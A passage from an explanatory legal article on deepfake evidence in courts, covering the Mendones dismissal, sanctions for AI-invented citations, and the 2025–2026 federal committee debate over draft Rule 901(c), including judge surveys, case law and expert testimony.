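The order binds only the parties. In California, only published appellate opinions bind trial courts, so another Alameda judge faced with similar videos could impose a fine instead. Lawyers can still urge other judges to adopt Kolakowski's reasoning. California did gain binding authority on invented citations in the same month, when the California Court of Appeal published *Noland v. Land* (2025) expressly "as a warning". The court imposed a monetary sanction on a lawyer who had not read the cases his AI tools cited.

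An appeal could have produced similar authority on deepfakes, but none had been reported by December 2026. California normally allows at most 180 days after judgment to appeal, so the deadline had almost certainly passed by then. The plaintiffs would also have faced an obstacle on appeal because they had missed the hearing at which they could have raised their procedural objections. In *Quinteros*, the appeal court refused to consider the lawyers' procedural objections because they had not raised them before the trial judge.

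Later penalties involving AI have mostly concerned citations, so they are only loosely comparable. One equally severe penalty came in December 2025 in *Couvrette*, a federal case in Oregon, when the judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claims with prejudice over fake citations and quotations. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs had lawyers, but evidence suggested that one plaintiff, a "serial self-represented litigator", had helped to generate the false material. The judge also cited the lead lawyer's "total lack of remorse". Not every court, therefore, follows Kolakowski's distinction between citations and evidence. In both *Mendones* and *Couvrette*, though, the judge ended the claim after linking the plaintiffs themselves to the fabrication.

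## The debate over new authentication rules, November 2025 to December 2026

On 5 November 2025, the day before Kolakowski refused to reconsider the dismissal, the federal committee on evidence rules discussed deepfakes again. Most of the meeting was held online because of a government shutdown, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues* (2025). Members questioned whether they needed a deepfake rule at all, according to Karp's *Fed. Judiciary Tackles Design, Need For AI Evidence Rules* (2025). In December the committee asked the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, to survey judges. By its next meeting, on 7 May 2026, the committee had the survey results and a fuller version of the draft it had been holding in reserve.

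### How draft Rule 901(c) would work

Under the text in Furman's May 2026 report, a party who opposes an item of evidence by claiming that generative AI fabricated it, in whole or in part, must first "present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". This applies the prima facie standard to the accusation, so simply calling the item a deepfake would not be enough.

If the opponent does this, the burden moves to the proponent, and the judge excludes the item unless the proponent meets the preponderance standard. According to the explanatory note, testimony from a witness who knows the speaker will not ordinarily be enough at this stage. An opponent who loses before the judge could still tell the jury that the item is fake, just as a defendant can argue that a confession was coerced after a judge has admitted it.

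The opponent must also give reasonable notice before trial, unless the judge excuses it. The draft sets no fixed deadline because a party may discover signs of fabrication during trial.

The committee's other proposal, Rule 707, covers only AI output that a party openly offers as such, so it would not reach deepfakes.

### Exhibit 6A under the draft

Daniel Capra, the Fordham law professor who drafts for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), discussed *Mendones* in an 11 April memo included in the committee's papers for its May meeting. He called the evidence "one of the worst deepfakes ever" and argued that Rule 901(c) would have helped Kolakowski with the exhibits she could not resolve.

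The draft applies only "if a party challenges" an item, and in *Mendones* the judge raised the doubt. Even if the draft had been in force in her court, the low standard would still have governed exhibit 6A unless the defendants had challenged it themselves. They would have had ample grounds, including the comparison with exhibit 36 and Maridol Mendones's sworn statement that AI was involved.

The plaintiffs would then have had to prove that 6A was probably genuine. A friend recognising Haas would not have been enough, but a sworn statement from Haas or the phone with the original recording might have been. Without such evidence, Kolakowski would have excluded the video.

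Excluding Exhibit 6A would not have ended the lawsuit. The plaintiffs would have lost one piece of evidence supporting their summary judgment motion, and probably the motion itself, but they could still have gone to trial. Kolakowski dismissed the case under her separate power to punish false filings, which the draft rule would not change. To use that power, she had already found that 6A was fake, so the draft rule would have changed little for this exhibit.

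It would have mattered more for exhibit 6B, which Kolakowski left unresolved. Mendones's statement about AI also covered 6B, so the defendants could have used it to shift the burden to the plaintiffs. If Kolakowski still could not decide whether the video was authentic, she would have had to exclude it, without forensic analysis, because the plaintiffs had not persuaded her. Capra is right about that exhibit, but his argument is weaker for exhibits 3, 21 and 27, where the defendants would first have needed evidence of fabrication and Kolakowski recorded only suspicion.

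The draft covers only generative AI, but someone could have pasted the man into the doorbell picture in exhibit 7 with ordinary editing software. The defendants would have had to show that AI was involved before the higher standard applied, even though either method deceives a court equally well.

The draft is also poorly suited to a summary judgment motion. Its main purpose is to keep fakes from juries, and its notice clause is meant to give the other side time to respond before trial. *Mendones* was dismissed before trial. It was also in state court, where the federal rule would not have applied unless California had adopted its own version.

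### Fifteen judges out of 931

The Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal trial judges in the second half of January 2026, and 931 of them, or 45 percent, responded. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that only 15 judges had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, most of them just once. Of the judges who had never seen such a challenge, 82 percent said they would require some initial showing before considering one, and a narrow majority wanted the rules amended.

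The figure of 15 is the number of judges who had encountered accusations of fake evidence, and some of those accusations may have been false. Like the committee's earlier tally of known cases, it excludes fakes that nobody questioned. The question covered only challenges by litigants, so it would also have missed a federal version of *Mendones*.

The 82 percent figure helps reformers less than it seems to, because it suggests that most judges would demand evidence from the accuser without any new rule. But judges cannot easily hold the proponent to the preponderance standard afterwards under the present Rule 901, so this is the part of the draft that requires amending the rule.

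The committee learned of a much more serious case from one judge's answer. Brinsa, a consultant who followed it up, writes that a confidential informant gave the government fabricated recordings that led to a person's indictment in a federal court in Texas. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed, with no explanation on the docket. The fabrication was revealed in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used generative AI.

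The Texas case is good evidence that a false recording can do great harm without leaving a ruling on authenticity for researchers to find. It supports Rule 901(c) less strongly. The rule would not cover the recordings if the informant did not use AI, and the federal rules of evidence, except those on privilege, do not apply to grand juries, which issue indictments.

### What courts did with deepfake claims

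Capra had told the committee in earlier memos that there would be "little for Rule 901(c) to do", because he had found no reported cases. In April he withdrew the remark and described several cases.

The most important decision was *Matter of M.S.*, which New York's highest court decided by four votes to three on 17 February 2026. In a family court case, one side had offered videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The majority held that nobody had properly authenticated the videos, but it did not find that they were fake. It gave no weight to the furniture and rooms matching the real home, reasoning that deepfakes are usually made from real images. It also pointed to the technical skill of a party who had possessed the videos.

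Judge Singas, dissenting, objected that the majority was demanding an expert to rebut a "patently baseless deepfake defense", and quoted the federal draft as a better approach. Under that draft, technical skill alone would hardly be evidence of fabrication, so the low standard would have applied and the videos would probably have been admitted. Rule 901(c) would therefore sometimes help the party offering the evidence.

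The Iowa courts were less receptive in *State v. Amyda*, the sexual abuse prosecution in which the defence called a video a deepfake without evidence. In the opinion Capra discusses, the Iowa Court of Appeals dismissed the theory as "bare conjecture" and found no error in admitting the video. But it also treated the claim as a question of weight, and the defence had been free to tell the jury without evidence that the video was fake. Capra conceded that the court had handled admissibility exactly as his draft would, which weakens the case for an amendment.

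*Burnley v. Valentin*, a federal case in Virginia about a settlement agreement, is a better argument for the higher standard. The defendant said a recorded phone call was a deepfake. The judge held a hearing and accepted the recording because a witness who knew the defendant's voice identified it, a test that a cloned voice could also pass.

In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a Nevada man suing a casino claimed that a 2.44-second jolt in its security footage proved someone had inserted speech he never said. The casino answered with a forensic analyst's report, the police filed a declaration about their body cameras, and the judge watched the footage and found no alteration. The court reached a sensible result under existing law, but the casino needed an expert to answer what the judge called a "personal belief".

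Canada has so far relied on existing law. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that under the council's guidance, which creates no new rules, judges are to decide deepfake claims on the rest of the evidence. It cites an Ontario judge who accepted that the technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body camera footage.

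### Is a deepfake just another forgery?

Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, thought the existing rules were adequate. According to the minutes attached to Furman's report, she said prosecutors and courts had dealt with edited photographs for many years. Some members agreed, arguing that forgeries have always been hard to detect and that litigants already call experts to authenticate disputed signatures. One member added that offering a deepfake is a crime, which should deter people. *Mendones* offers little support for that last argument, since the plaintiffs filed their videos anyway and Kolakowski decided against referring them to prosecutors.

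Professor Ed Cheng makes a more ambitious case against a new rule in an essay that Capra's memo quotes at length. People trust video because it used to be hard to fake. As faking becomes easy, he argues, jurors will trust video less and rely instead on the witness who presents it, so the rules can stay as they are. Capra replied that jurors would be fooled for a long time before they adjusted, and that they would then distrust genuine videos as well as fake ones. His second point is stronger, because general distrust would not help a tenant whose only proof is a genuine recording.

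Furman accepted that courts had coped with forgery but thought deepfakes were different because they are easy to make, hard to detect, and hard for a juror to put out of mind. Rene Valladares, the federal public defender on the committee, wanted to publish the draft for comment before the problem became widespread. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, had already warned that someone could alter surveillance footage to place an innocent person at a crime scene.

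Shapiro also asked how an opponent could ever produce evidence of fabrication if the best fakes are undetectable. Capra answered that the circumstances might supply it, such as the device a file came from or its place among other genuine files. Furman had the opposite worry, that a defendant might shift the burden just by swearing that he was not the person in the video. Shapiro and Furman could both be right, depending on who appears in the recording. A defendant who appears in it can easily deny it under oath. The videos in *Mendones* were of a third person, Haas, whom the defendants would have had to find to get such a denial.

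Capra expected judges to become better than jurors at spotting fakes because they see so many more exhibits. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier identify the assumption behind this in a paper introduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). The federal rules assume that whoever decides authenticity can tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough, or at least knows when they can't. But experience helps only if judges learn which of their rulings were wrong, and a judge who admits a skilful fake usually won't find out. A better reason to give judges the decision is that they can order a party to produce the original file before any juror sees the video.

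Members also disagreed about how broadly the higher standard should apply. James Dever, the judge who chairs the parent committee on federal rules, asked why it should cover only AI fakes, and Furman wondered about extending it to every alleged forgery, which would remove the need to define generative AI. Capra resisted because this would unsettle the law on other evidence, including social media posts. Exhibit 7 supports Furman's suggestion, but the broader rule would lead to more disputes over ordinary documents.

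### The October meeting and the delay

Given the disagreement, Furman proposed hearing from technical experts and trial lawyers in the autumn instead of publishing the draft. The committee agreed without a vote. It also held back Rule 707, which had drawn 59 written comments by the deadline, only three of which supported it without qualification. Baker Botts' *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* (2026) advised lawyers in eastern Virginia to raise disputes over AI evidence early in a case, since they would have no uniform rule to rely on.

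If the committee had published a draft of Rule 901(c) in the summer of 2026, the rule could have taken effect on 1 December 2028 at the earliest. Furman acknowledged that waiting would delay it by another year. On the same timetable, the earliest date is now 1 December 2029, and only if the committee publishes a draft in 2027.

Capra kept refining the text, and in September, Brinsa reports, he proposed listing eight kinds of fact that could support an opponent's initial showing. They include odd metadata, a missing original file, gaps in the chain of custody, faults in the sound, and independent evidence that contradicts the item. At most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear in the recording. Exhibit 6A would have met several of them because it had strange metadata and mismatched lips, and exhibit 36 contradicted it. A better fake might have no visible faults but could still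 lack an original file.

The experts spoke in Boston on 15 October. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the purpose was to decide whether Rules 707 and 901(c) were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee that she did not believe any scientific method would be able to detect AI images in the future. She added that each company has its own watermarking system, so there is no universal way to check a file. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic media.

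IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) made this warning its headline. Anderson's remark about the future is a prediction, and both speakers work on provenance labels, the main alternative to detection. If they are right, both sides of the argument are stronger, because courts would need more protection from fakes, but a party challenging an exhibit would find it harder to produce the evidence needed to trigger Rule 901(c).

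The meeting did not end the deadlock. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. It cited worries about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. In December 2026, federal judges were still applying the prima facie standard to video, no matter how strong the evidence was that it was fake.

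### California

Furman pointed out in May that states often model their evidence rules on the federal ones, and that deepfakes may reach state courts first, particularly in family cases. California's Senate Bill 11 of 2025 called for the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to review how AI affects evidence and develop any rules judges needed to assess claims that evidence was fabricated. Commentary that Capra reproduced for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules lists California, New York and Texas as states where policymakers were working on deepfake evidence.

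To cover a case like *Mendones*, a California rule based on the federal draft would also have to let the judge question a video's authenticity when neither party does. It would also need to set a procedure for disputed video filed with a motion, months before any trial.
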